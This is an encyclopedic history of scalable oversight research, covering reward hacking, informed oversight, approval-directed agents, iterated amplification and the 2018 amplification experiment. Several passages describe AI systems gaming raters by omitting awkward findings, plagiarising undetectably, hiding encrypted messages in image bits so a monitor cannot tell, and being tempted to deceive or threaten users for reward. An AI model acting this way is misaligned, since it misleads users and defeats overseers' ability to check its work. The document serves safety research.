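# The history of scalable oversight research, 2014–2026

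## What scalable oversight is and how the problem was first stated

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems reliably as they become harder for people to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field its name. The problem is a little older, and researchers have since changed what they mean by the name.

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgments, because for many tasks nobody can write down a rule for good work. A human judge scores the system's output, and training adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. Training tends to remove mistakes that the judge notices, because they lower the score. Mistakes that the judge cannot see have no such effect, and training will reinforce any that make the work look better.

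Suppose a couple buying a house uses an AI system to summarize the sixty-page survey. To train the system, its developer paid people to compare pairs of survey summaries and pick the better one. These raters knew little about buildings and did not read the surveys, which would have taken an hour each. In one pair, the first summary was somewhat tedious, but it reported damp in the cellar wall and said the surveyor could not trace the cause. The second read well but left out the damp. The raters would have caught a wrong address or a contradiction, but they could not detect an omission without reading the survey, so they picked the second summary. After thousands of similar comparisons, the system learned to write smooth summaries that leave out awkward findings. Its ratings rose throughout training, although nobody had told it to hide anything.

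Put numbers on it. Say the first summary deserves 8 out of 10 and looks like a 6, while the second deserves 4 and looks like a 9. Training has access only to the 6 and the 9. More generally, the score of an output $a$ is its real quality plus the judge's error:

$$S(a) = Q(a) + E(a)$$

A system can raise $S$ by doing better work or by finding outputs for which $E$ is large. A more capable system is better at both, and when good work is difficult, finding such outputs can be easier.

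### Rewards and reward models

Researchers usually study this problem in reinforcement learning. A system, called an agent, takes actions and receives a number, called the reward. The training algorithm changes the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The score can serve as the reward in a video game, but a house survey has no score, so the reward has to come from an overseer (or judge), the person or model whose evaluation trains or checks the system.

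Training can require far more rewards than people have time to give. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human evaluations, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model inherits the raters' blind spots. It also adds errors of its own because it must extrapolate to outputs unlike any that people rated.

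Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Amodei and colleagues illustrated it with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If the designers notice that clean offices go with heavy use of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure that normally tracks a goal stops tracking it once people optimize hard for the measure. The paper also describes real cases. In one, an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC.

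Amodei and colleagues thought these blunders had common causes, such as an agent's reliance on imperfect sensors to confirm the state of the world, so the next designer might repeat them. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered an agent that learns a video game from its score. If it finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers cared about. A better learner is more likely to find the glitch, so there is reason to expect the problem to grow as agents improve.

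### Indirect normativity

One way to avoid giving an AI the wrong goal is not to write the goal down directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this option in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 14*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarizes the four ways he considered of choosing an AI's motives. Direct specification means working out what people value and coding it in, as in Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Domesticity means limiting the range of things the AI would interfere with. Augmentation means starting from a creature whose motives are already decent and making it smarter. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for finding out what to value and leaving the AI to carry it out. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* says that this procedure typically refers to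 what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The entry's reading list includes a formalization that Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, published in April 2012.

The case for the indirect route depends on the direct one going badly, as it seems to, but the reading-group post raises some doubt about that. Stories of botched specifications show only that a few people who spend a little time on the problem fail to solve it. A thousand researchers with a decade might do better. On the other side, the post cites the thesis that value is fragile, meaning that a specification with one small error may be worth as little as a phone number with one wrong digit. It notes that people dispute how far this is true.

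Indirect normativity matters for oversight because it replaces the question of what goals an AI should have with the question of whose judgment should count, and after how much thought. Bostrom's judge is hypothetical, and nobody can collect ratings from an idealized deliberation, so developers have nothing to train on. In the same year, Christiano proposed a more practical version, the approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest. That overseer can be an ordinary person with a few hours to think, but the problem is then that person's limited ability to judge the agent's actions.

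### Too little attention to go round

Scalable oversight was first named as a problem of limited time. Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) for ordinary machine-learning researchers. They left superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and invited loose speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and sorted five problems by their source. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has specified the wrong objective. Unsafe exploration and failures in unfamiliar conditions arise from the learning process, even with a correct objective. Scalable oversight covers cases where the designer knows how to evaluate the agent correctly but lacks the time to do it often. The name was not yet settled, and the paper's abstract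 uses "scalable supervision".

In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It can check by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object on the floor. Its designers would ideally train it on something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours of close inspection. At every step of training, though, they can only use signals that are quick to measure, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible, and these miss the dirt under the rug. The research question is how to use a limited "oversight budget" so that a few careful evaluations make up for the errors in many quick ones.

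Their main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which drew heavily on an informal essay by one of them. Suppose an agent plays $N$ episodes, and episode $i$ has true reward $R_i$. The agent sees $R_i$ for only a small subset of the episodes, but the researchers still grade it on the total over all $N$. The simplest approach is to learn only from the episodes with visible rewards, which is very slow. A good method would use the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible. It might train a reward model to predict the missing rewards. They were most interested in the version where the agent chooses which episodes to ask about.

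Amodei and colleagues placed much of their hope in the agent finding easily observed proxies on its own and learning when they hold. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. They also expected this arrangement to encourage openness. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's quick reaction no longer predicts the real evaluation, and a robot that gets most of its information from that reaction has a reason to keep it reliable.

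The paper proposed experiments but reported none. The easiest was a standard control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward visible in only a random 10% of episodes. Next came Atari games, in which an agent might learn from a handful of real reward signals plus the score shown on the screen. Researchers could tempt the agent by letting it alter the displayed score without altering the true one. If the display was removed, the agent might learn from the answers to a few well-chosen questions, such as how many points it earned when a certain enemy ship blew up. After Atari, the paper suggested tasks with more complex rewards, such as robot locomotion, where a person could supply the rewards directly if the agent learned efficiently enough.

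They sketched two other approaches. In distant supervision, people give information about the system's decisions in aggregate, or noisy hints about individual decisions. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, delegates the details to sub-agents and rewards them for completing their tasks, so scarce human evaluation is needed only for the top-level agent. They added in a footnote that the sub-agents may fail to serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent may fail to serve the person's.

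All of this assumes that the time-consuming evaluation is correct when someone does carry it out. That seems fair for an office, since a person who spends hours looking will find the mess under the rug.

### Overseers who look and still cannot tell

Within months, Taylor and colleagues at MIRI questioned that assumption under the name "informed oversight", one of eight research topics in their agenda. They started from approval-directed agents, which seem safe if a smarter overseer, given time, can reliably assess a simpler agent. Following Christiano, they argued that being smarter is not enough for the overseer to assess the agent reliably.

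Their first example is a system that people train to write original novels. Even a system much less intelligent than its human judge could plagiarize without being caught, because copying a book is easier than finding out which book was copied. Simple rewriting could defeat a text search, even though a person comparing the two novels would see the plagiarism at once.

The second example is less realistic, as they admitted, but harder to get around. System A makes pictures of cats, and system B has to ensure that A is not sending messages to system C. The lowest-order bits of each picture, which have almost no visible effect, should be random. But A can hide a message there by encrypting it with C's public key, and the message will look random to anyone without C's private key, including B. So B has no effective way to tell whether a picture contains a message, even if B is more intelligent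 than A.

Christiano also proposed the remedy, which was to train the system to output a report $r$ with each action $a$. For the novelist, $a$ is the story and $r$ could be a list of the works it borrows from. The overseer would use the report to decide how to reward the action, and would reward the report for being informative, even when the information counted against the action. Taylor and colleagues did not know how to train for both aims at once. The aims conflict when a story is plagiarised, because an honest report earns more reward for the report but less for the story. They also did not know what form a report should take in general. A list of books would not expose a hidden message, and a report designed to reveal either problem might miss an offence that nobody has thought of.

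The MIRI agenda explicitly distinguished informed oversight from the problem in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with expensive feedback. Informed oversight can be difficult even when feedback is cheap, because the system is complex and possibly deceptive. The agenda also set a stricter standard by requiring solutions to work for systems much more capable than any that existed. It warned that if safety techniques fail to keep up with capability, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently.

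### From scarce judges to weaker judges

The term "scalable oversight" came from one of the two 2016 documents but was later used for a problem closer to the one in the other. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), written at the AI company Anthropic, used the term for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper credited the term to Amodei and colleagues but shifted the emphasis from the overseer's time to the overseer's ability.

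Their example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is getting medical advice from a language model. Such a model has memorized more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The question is whether a group of people with no medical training can get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Accepting only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence would help somewhat, but a model can be consistently wrong.

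This is a harder problem than the 2016 one, and a little statistics shows why. Suppose $n$ people rate the same answer, each with an independent random error of variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose they also share a bias $b$, an error they all make in the same direction. The expected squared error of their average rating is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More ratings shrink the second term but not the first. In the 2016 problem, $b$ is near zero for a careful evaluation, and the difficulty is that careful evaluations are scarce. In the medical example, the difficulty is $b$ itself, because another thousand laypeople would mostly share the same misconceptions.

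In the situation described in 2016, a developer can also occasionally do a thorough inspection to check whether the easily obtained signals still work. If no available person can recognize a right answer, this check is impossible, and an oversight method could fail without anyone noticing. Bowman and colleagues proposed studying the problem on tasks where specialists still outperform the model and can grade the results afterwards, and they tried a simplified version of this approach in a small first experiment.

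Deception also becomes a greater concern. The argument that a robot has no reason to hide the mess depends on an eventual inspection finding it. If even a long inspection would miss the mess, the robot benefits from hiding it. Bowman and colleagues therefore expected any solution to involve getting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models.

The newer meaning has largely taken over. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) even attributes the concern with overseers less capable than the system to the 2016 paper. But the shortage of human attention remains, and AI agents that work quickly and in bulk have made it worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both problems, noting that an agent may act faster than a person can review or outside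 the reviewer's expertise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and reports no known literature on how human oversight could keep pace with large volumes of AI output, for instance when AI systems run experiments and write the code for them. That may overstate the gap, since a reward model extends a few human judgments to many outputs, though it does not help anyone understand the code.

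Few people worked on these problems, and they moved between a small number of organizations. Christiano began his essays in 2014 and was at OpenAI in 2017, when it published joint work on learning from human preferences with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) traces two of the best-known proposals to 2018. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, came from OpenAI, and recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, came from DeepMind. Ought, a non-profit, ran experiments on splitting up reasoning from 2018 to 2023. In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted from 2023 to 2024, and the UK government founded its AI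 Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023.

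## Christiano's early programme: approval and amplification, 2014–2018

Christiano worked out the approval-directed agent, and most of the ideas that grew from it, in blog essays. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want (Filan, 2021). He kept returning in the essays to one plan, in which a person who can judge a weak AI system uses that system's help to become a better judge, and can then train a stronger system. He spent four years trying to specify how this could work, and published many reasons it might fail.

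### Approval-directed agents

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a reference website's copy of the 2014 essay, describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For every available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Hugh's rating of } a\right]$$

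A goal-directed agent whose objective was to win at chess would pick whatever moves served that objective, including moves that Hugh could not follow. Arthur instead plays the moves that Hugh would think good. A move has to look good to both of them, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than those of the weaker player. That is a serious handicap, and it raises the question of why Hugh should not play the game himself.

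Christiano's answer was that Hugh rarely has to rate anything. Arthur works from a prediction of Hugh's ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many agents. The imagined Hugh can also have hours for each decision, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can judge in finer detail too. In chess, he might rate the program's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its moves. If Arthur makes billions of these choices every second, and each is the one Hugh would favour after long thought, the resulting play could be far better than Hugh's own.

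How cautious Arthur is depends on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge, puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur accepts a 1% chance of disaster. Christiano suggested that Hugh should penalize needless caution only slightly. If Hugh gives 0.995 for turning back from a sound bridge, turning back has an expected rating of $0.99 \times 0.995 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.995$, which is higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur turns back. Hugh could also give a low rating to any crossing that Arthur makes without knowing that the bridge is safe.

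Christiano thought this design had several advantages over giving an agent a goal. One is that the overseer needs to know much less. Anyone who writes down a goal for a very powerful agent has to say which futures are good, perhaps over billions of years, whereas Hugh can rate an action well enough by knowing only what the agent knows. If the agent must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence. This lower requirement made approval a more practical form of Bostrom's indirect normativity.

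Approval-directed agents should also be easier to correct. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, but Arthur will accept a new design, or even a new overseer, if Hugh approves of the change. If Hugh wants Arthur to shut down, he will rate shutting down highest. Christiano expected small errors to do little harm. If Hugh didn't care much and rated actions superficially, Arthur would act carelessly and people would soon notice.

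That last claim seems too optimistic. The raters of house-survey summaries were superficial too, and training on their ratings produced a system that left out the damp. Christiano acknowledged that an agent that maximizes approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He proposed making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur would then never search for ways to exploit Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

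The remedy requires control over what happens inside the agent. In 2014 Christiano conceded that developers would have little such control if they found their agent by black-box search, testing many candidates and keeping those that behave well, but he thought they were unlikely to build AI that way. He later withdrew this part of the essay. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, raises much the same problem, and he made solving it his main priority.

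### Getting a stronger overseer from a weaker one

Approval works best when the overseer is very smart, and on 21 December 2014 Christiano proposed a way to get such an overseer, which he called bootstrapping. When Hugh rates one of Arthur's proposals, he can ask Arthur for help. He oversees that help in the same way, again with Arthur assisting. The developers never have to follow this regress to the end. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some probability that they ask the real Hugh for a rating, and they train a model on the ratings they collect. At the start Arthur is useless, so Hugh rates alone. As Arthur improves, he and Hugh together make a better overseer, whose ratings train a better Arthur.

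Christiano later gave a more concrete version that he thought programmers could already write, though it would perform poorly. A learner, A, proposes an action, and the system usually takes it. Occasionally a human operator scores the action between −1 and 1, after using other approval-directed assistants to look for faults. A second learner, B, can rebut A's case for an action, which resembles the debate method that OpenAI proposed in 2018. Christiano had originally included a less intelligent filter to screen what both learners told the operator. He dropped it because the learners might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He remarked that this might be a bad omen of surprises to come.

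### What Christiano meant by scalable

Christiano wanted methods that he called scalable, which Arbital's *Scalable AI control* describes as methods that will continue to work, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. A method is not scalable if it will eventually break down, or if it works only as long as researchers keep making new discoveries. A scalable method may impose a modest fixed burden, such as making future systems 1% harder to deploy.

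The essay gives two examples of methods that fail. In the first, a user presses a button to reward a learning agent for doing what the user asks. This is fine while the agent is weak, but it becomes more dangerous as the agent improves. If the agent is a world-class party planner, the user cannot tell whether the best-looking plan would make the best party, and training favours the plan that looks best. A capable agent would also have a reason to deceive or threaten the user, because its training rewards only the button press. In the second example, engineers train a car to copy a recorded human driver. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, and the car will copy that delay however good the learning algorithm becomes, so copying falls further behind what AI could do as AI improves.

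To find such failures, Christiano imagined a learner so good that it always produced whatever output earned the most reward. He did not mean this as a forecast, and he guessed that AI would turn out all right without any special effort. He compared himself to someone designing safety features for a car company's 2018 model, who would invent nothing by assuming that the car would already have every sensible feature.

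In his 2017 talk *Scalable AI control*, which had the same title as the essay, Christiano turned the test into a research target. He proposed that researchers look for an "aligned analog" of each kind of AI that works, meaning a version that does what people want, is nearly as efficient, and stays that way as the underlying techniques improve. If the aligned version is much less efficient, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and the systems they leave unaligned will gain influence. Much of the later argument about Christiano's proposals was therefore about whether the aligned versions would be efficient enough.

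### Capability amplification

In October 2016 Christiano isolated the step on which bootstrapping depends and named it capability amplification. Defining good behaviour for a powerful system is very hard, but it may be easier to define a procedure that takes any policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) and produces a better one.

In his example, someone asks a question-answering system $A$ whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and $A$ does not know. A person with access to $A$ then asks how to measure solubility, and $A$ replies that one measures how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and $A$ gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and $A$ together form the amplified policy, $A^+$, which can answer a question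 that $A$ cannot answer alone.

The amplified policy may be extravagant. If $A$ takes a second to run, $A^+$ can take a day and consult $A$ thousands of times, so long as the result is better. The process can even start from a policy that does nothing, in which case the first amplification is just a person working unaided. Christiano called a policy $C$ reachable from $A$ if a chain of policies $B_0 = A, B_1, \ldots, B_n = C$ connects them, with

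$$B_i^+ \succeq B_{i+1}$$

at each step, where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". Every policy in the chain must be one that developers can run efficiently.

He looked for cases where the chain has to stop, which he called obstructions. Suppose one person's brain holds a random yes or no for every possible string of ones and zeros, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the string to that person at one digit per second. A string of 86,401 digits is too long to read in a day, so no number of amplification rounds can reveal its answer. This hardly matters if the answers are random, but it would matter if they held information about how to act effectively.

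A less artificial case is writing a good textbook on general relativity with workers who have never seen calculus and who each work for only one day. Probably none of them could come to understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group, which would still have to explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard. He also rated amplification as less tractable than his other research problems and a poor choice for machine-learning researchers, but two years later he was the first author of a machine-learning paper about it.

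### ALBA and iterated distillation and amplification

ALBA, another 2016 proposal, makes amplification part of a complete training scheme. It assumes that developers already have a good reinforcement-learning algorithm and lack only a trustworthy reward. A human expert trains a weak agent through demonstrations or feedback. The expert and the agent then work together and spend longer on each decision, so they make better decisions than the agent does alone. Their joint judgments supply the reward for training a new agent, and the process repeats.

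Christiano wrote the scheme as a program, *alba*, and ran it with stand-ins for AI capabilities that did not exist. This forced him to be precise, and in the program's description he acknowledged several "deal-breaking problems". In his 2017 talk, he listed what still had to be solved. The expert must be able to train a weaker agent, learning must be robust and need few human evaluations, and the person and the agent together, given time, must outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned.

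By 2018 the general scheme had the name iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting it consult many copies of an AI assistant on parts of a problem. Distillation trains one fast model to reproduce the answers of that slower system. Each round produces a new assistant from the old one:

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

where $H$ is the human.

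Suppose developers want to build an excellent personal assistant. They first train $A_0$ to imitate a competent human assistant. It is no smarter than the person it imitates, but it is faster, and the developers can run many copies. The human asks one copy to find a time for a weekly meeting, another to handle the lunch order and another to handle the household budget, then combines their reports. This is slow and expensive, but the human and the copies together make better decisions than $A_0$ does alone. The developers train $A_1$ to reproduce those decisions quickly, and in the next round the human works with copies of $A_1$.

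Distillation limits the computation needed to run the assistant. If a person always consulted two assistants, starting with ones that know nothing, and every distillation were perfect, the assistant after $n$ rounds would match a team of $2^n - 1$ people, which is more than a million people after twenty rounds. The finished assistant would still be a single network that answers each question in one run.

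AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was a successful precedent for amplification. Its neural network suggests moves, a search explores where they lead and picks a better one, and the network learns to predict the search's choice. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the two schemes and explains why amplification cannot simply use the same search. Using such a search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but letting a system think for longer might, if the system is already close to aligned.

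Researchers also had to choose how to distil the amplified overseer into a new model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes imitative amplification, which trains a model $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, a human answering questions with access to $M$. In the full proposal, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ also inspects $M$ during training as a check. Alternatively, the amplified overseer can score the new model's answers, and the model can be trained to score well. The model can then find answers that the overseer would never have produced, but this brings back the incentive to find answers that the overseer overrates.

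### HCH and the assumptions behind each round

If distillation were perfect and the rounds went on for ever, the result would be close to something that Christiano had defined in January 2016. He imagined Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". With $H(Q, M)$ for Hugh's answer to question $Q$ when he has machine $M$, the definition is

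$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \mathrm{HCH})$$

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment. Nobody can build HCH, but developers could try to approximate it.

Hugh, asked to prove a theorem, might decide that he could do it given three smaller results, and pass each one to the machine. The copy that receives one might split it again, until some copy gets a question it can answer directly and passes the answer back up. This works only if the questions keep getting smaller. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree grows for ever and no copy works on the problem. The equation may then have more than one solution. One bad solution would be a message so persuasive that everyone who receives it repeats it. Christiano agreed that the definition does not exclude such cases and that researchers would have to rule them out separately.

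The trees are enormous. With ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each, the total is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \cdots + 10^9 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}$$

working days, or about three million years. One guess in the discussion of HCH was that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though the person who made it added that most people were less optimistic.

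For the scheme to produce a capable and aligned assistant, at least three things must be true. Distillation must yield a faster agent without introducing harmful aims or losing something the overseer values. Amplification must combine aligned agents into a system that is still aligned. And some people, given unlimited time, memory and assistants like themselves, must be able to eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could. The non-profit Ought set out to gather evidence on the last two.

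The first two have to hold in every round. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through fifty rounds would be about 60%. "Aligned" may also have no definite meaning apart from how capable an agent is. A reward that tracks human happiness in ordinary life may stop tracking it in circumstances that only a much stronger agent could bring about. The first agent may look aligned mainly because it is too weak to bring them about.

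### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote a long critique of amplification, to which Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be attacking a straw man. His general complaint was that Christiano had an answer to each objection individually, but Yudkowsky could not see a single set-up in which all the answers held at once.

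Yudkowsky's most basic point was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He illustrated this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which an English speaker follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside cannot make it order the food he likes. Similarly, a tree of well-meaning people who each spend a day on a fragment of a task might carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not constrain it.

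Christiano replied that he was not assuming aligned parts always form an aligned whole. He thought misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, so he proposed starting with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combining them in ways that add none, and repeating the process. This narrows the problem, but somebody still has to recognize harmful optimization inside a very large system, and Christiano did not claim to know how to do that yet.

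Yudkowsky also doubted that the tree could be clever enough. He imagined agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can master algebra by evening. He did not see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method of training neural networks, unless they were blindly operating some other program that did the thinking. Christiano replied that running the experiment would be one obvious way to convince Yudkowsky, though inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he hoped they could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test those.

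The comparison with AlphaGo Zero did not reassure Yudkowsky either. In Go, the rules decide who has won, so training has an outside check. He described a Go network whose moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer. One could train a second network to produce those better moves immediately, then repeat the process. But if the original network's moves stop improving at some point, so will its successors', because the procedure never uses the results of games. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers that way.

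Yudkowsky was excited by the idea of imitating people exactly. Suppose developers ask for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. They can easily check that it does, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this, since it would write only what the programmer would write. Yudkowsky thought this protection would quickly disappear if the imitation were imperfect. He also argued that an AI able to imitate a person closely enough would already be powerful enough to hide things from its makers.

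Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said he was not relying on it. He hoped to catch hidden side effects by solving the informed oversight problem, which MIRI had described in 2016, of giving a smarter overseer insight into how the agent reached its decision. He would combine this with techniques for preventing rare but disastrous failures. If someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he said, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. The disagreement therefore depended on whether these two problems, which both men regarded as unsolved, could be solved.

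Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about computational overhead. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version of the proposal that trained a million predictors and weeded out the unfaithful ones, which would require a million times as much computation. Christiano said he had offered this only as one possibility and had since become pessimistic about it. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed".

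Neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned and powerful AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and argued that rival approaches, including MIRI's own, would meet most of them too. His argument is a fair defence of working on amplification, but not a reason to expect it to succeed.

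The same spring, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, in small pieces. He gave $3,000 to Eric Langlois for an intuitive argument that security amplification (using amplification to make a system more secure) is likely to be harder than it may seem.

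### The 2018 experiment

In October 2018 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, reported the first machine-learning test of the scheme. They trained an agent, $X$, to answer questions about a large body of facts, such as a map of connections between points. $H$, the expert, can break a question into simpler ones but never sees all the facts. They ran four processes at once:

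1. $H$ receives a question $Q$, asks a subquestion $Q_1$ and gets $X$'s answer $A_1$. After $k$ such exchanges, $H$ gives a final answer $A$. The computer stores the whole transcript, $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from the transcripts to predict what $H$ will ask and answer.
3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and, with $X$'s help, answers a much larger number of questions.
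4. $X$ learns to give the answers from the third process directly, without any subquestions.

Using $H'$ saves the expert's time. At first $X$ answers at random, and $H$ can answer only questions that need no help. $X$ learns those answers, so $H$ and $X$ together can answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ then learns those answers too.

The researchers tried this on five puzzles, with a short hand-written program in place of the human expert. The last column of the table shows how many times they consulted the program.

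| Task | Question for $X$ | How $H$ splits it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after $k$ repetitions of one shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
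| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |

The shuffle can be worked by hand. Take five items and a shuffle $\sigma$ that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 back to 1. The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 shuffles, written $\sigma^{13}(1)$. $H$ knows two rules:

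$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

Since $13 = 2 \times 6 + 1$, $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^6(1)$ and gets 3, then asks for $\sigma^6(3)$ and gets 5. $H$ then looks up a single shuffle of 5, which gives the answer, 2. Earlier in training, $X$ had to learn about six shuffles in the same way, from two questions about three shuffles. $H$ can work out three shuffles from single look-ups without help.

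Without a trained model, following these rules to the end would take 13 look-ups, as many as shuffling 13 times. Training $X$ to answer the question about six shuffles in one step reduces the number of look-ups. In the experiment, $X$ began with two or three shuffles, and each further level of splitting doubled the range, until $X$ could handle up to 63.

Christiano and colleagues compared the results with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown and needed about twice as much computation per question. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to $H$, compared with tens of millions of correct examples for supervised learning. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) stressed that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, which the method did.

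Each level of splitting added some error, because $H$ needs several correct subanswers to get one answer right. If $X$ were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, two subanswers would both be right only about 98% of the time. The loss of accuracy in the experiment was small, but the trees were also shallow.

The result addresses one practical worry by showing that training can be stable when a model learns from a target that depends on the model itself and no one supplies correct answers. It does little to settle the points that divided Christiano and Yudkowsky. The researchers chose puzzles that they knew how to split up perfectly, and they wrote that the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. No human took part, though OpenAI planned to involve people later. The agent learned by copying answers, whereas the researchers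 expected many important applications to train it on a reward. They also started with a set of questions that covered every subquestion $H$ might ask, but the designer of a realistic system would have to construct such a set. The puzzles could not show whether alignment survives amplification, because the worst that $X$ could do was give a wrong answer.

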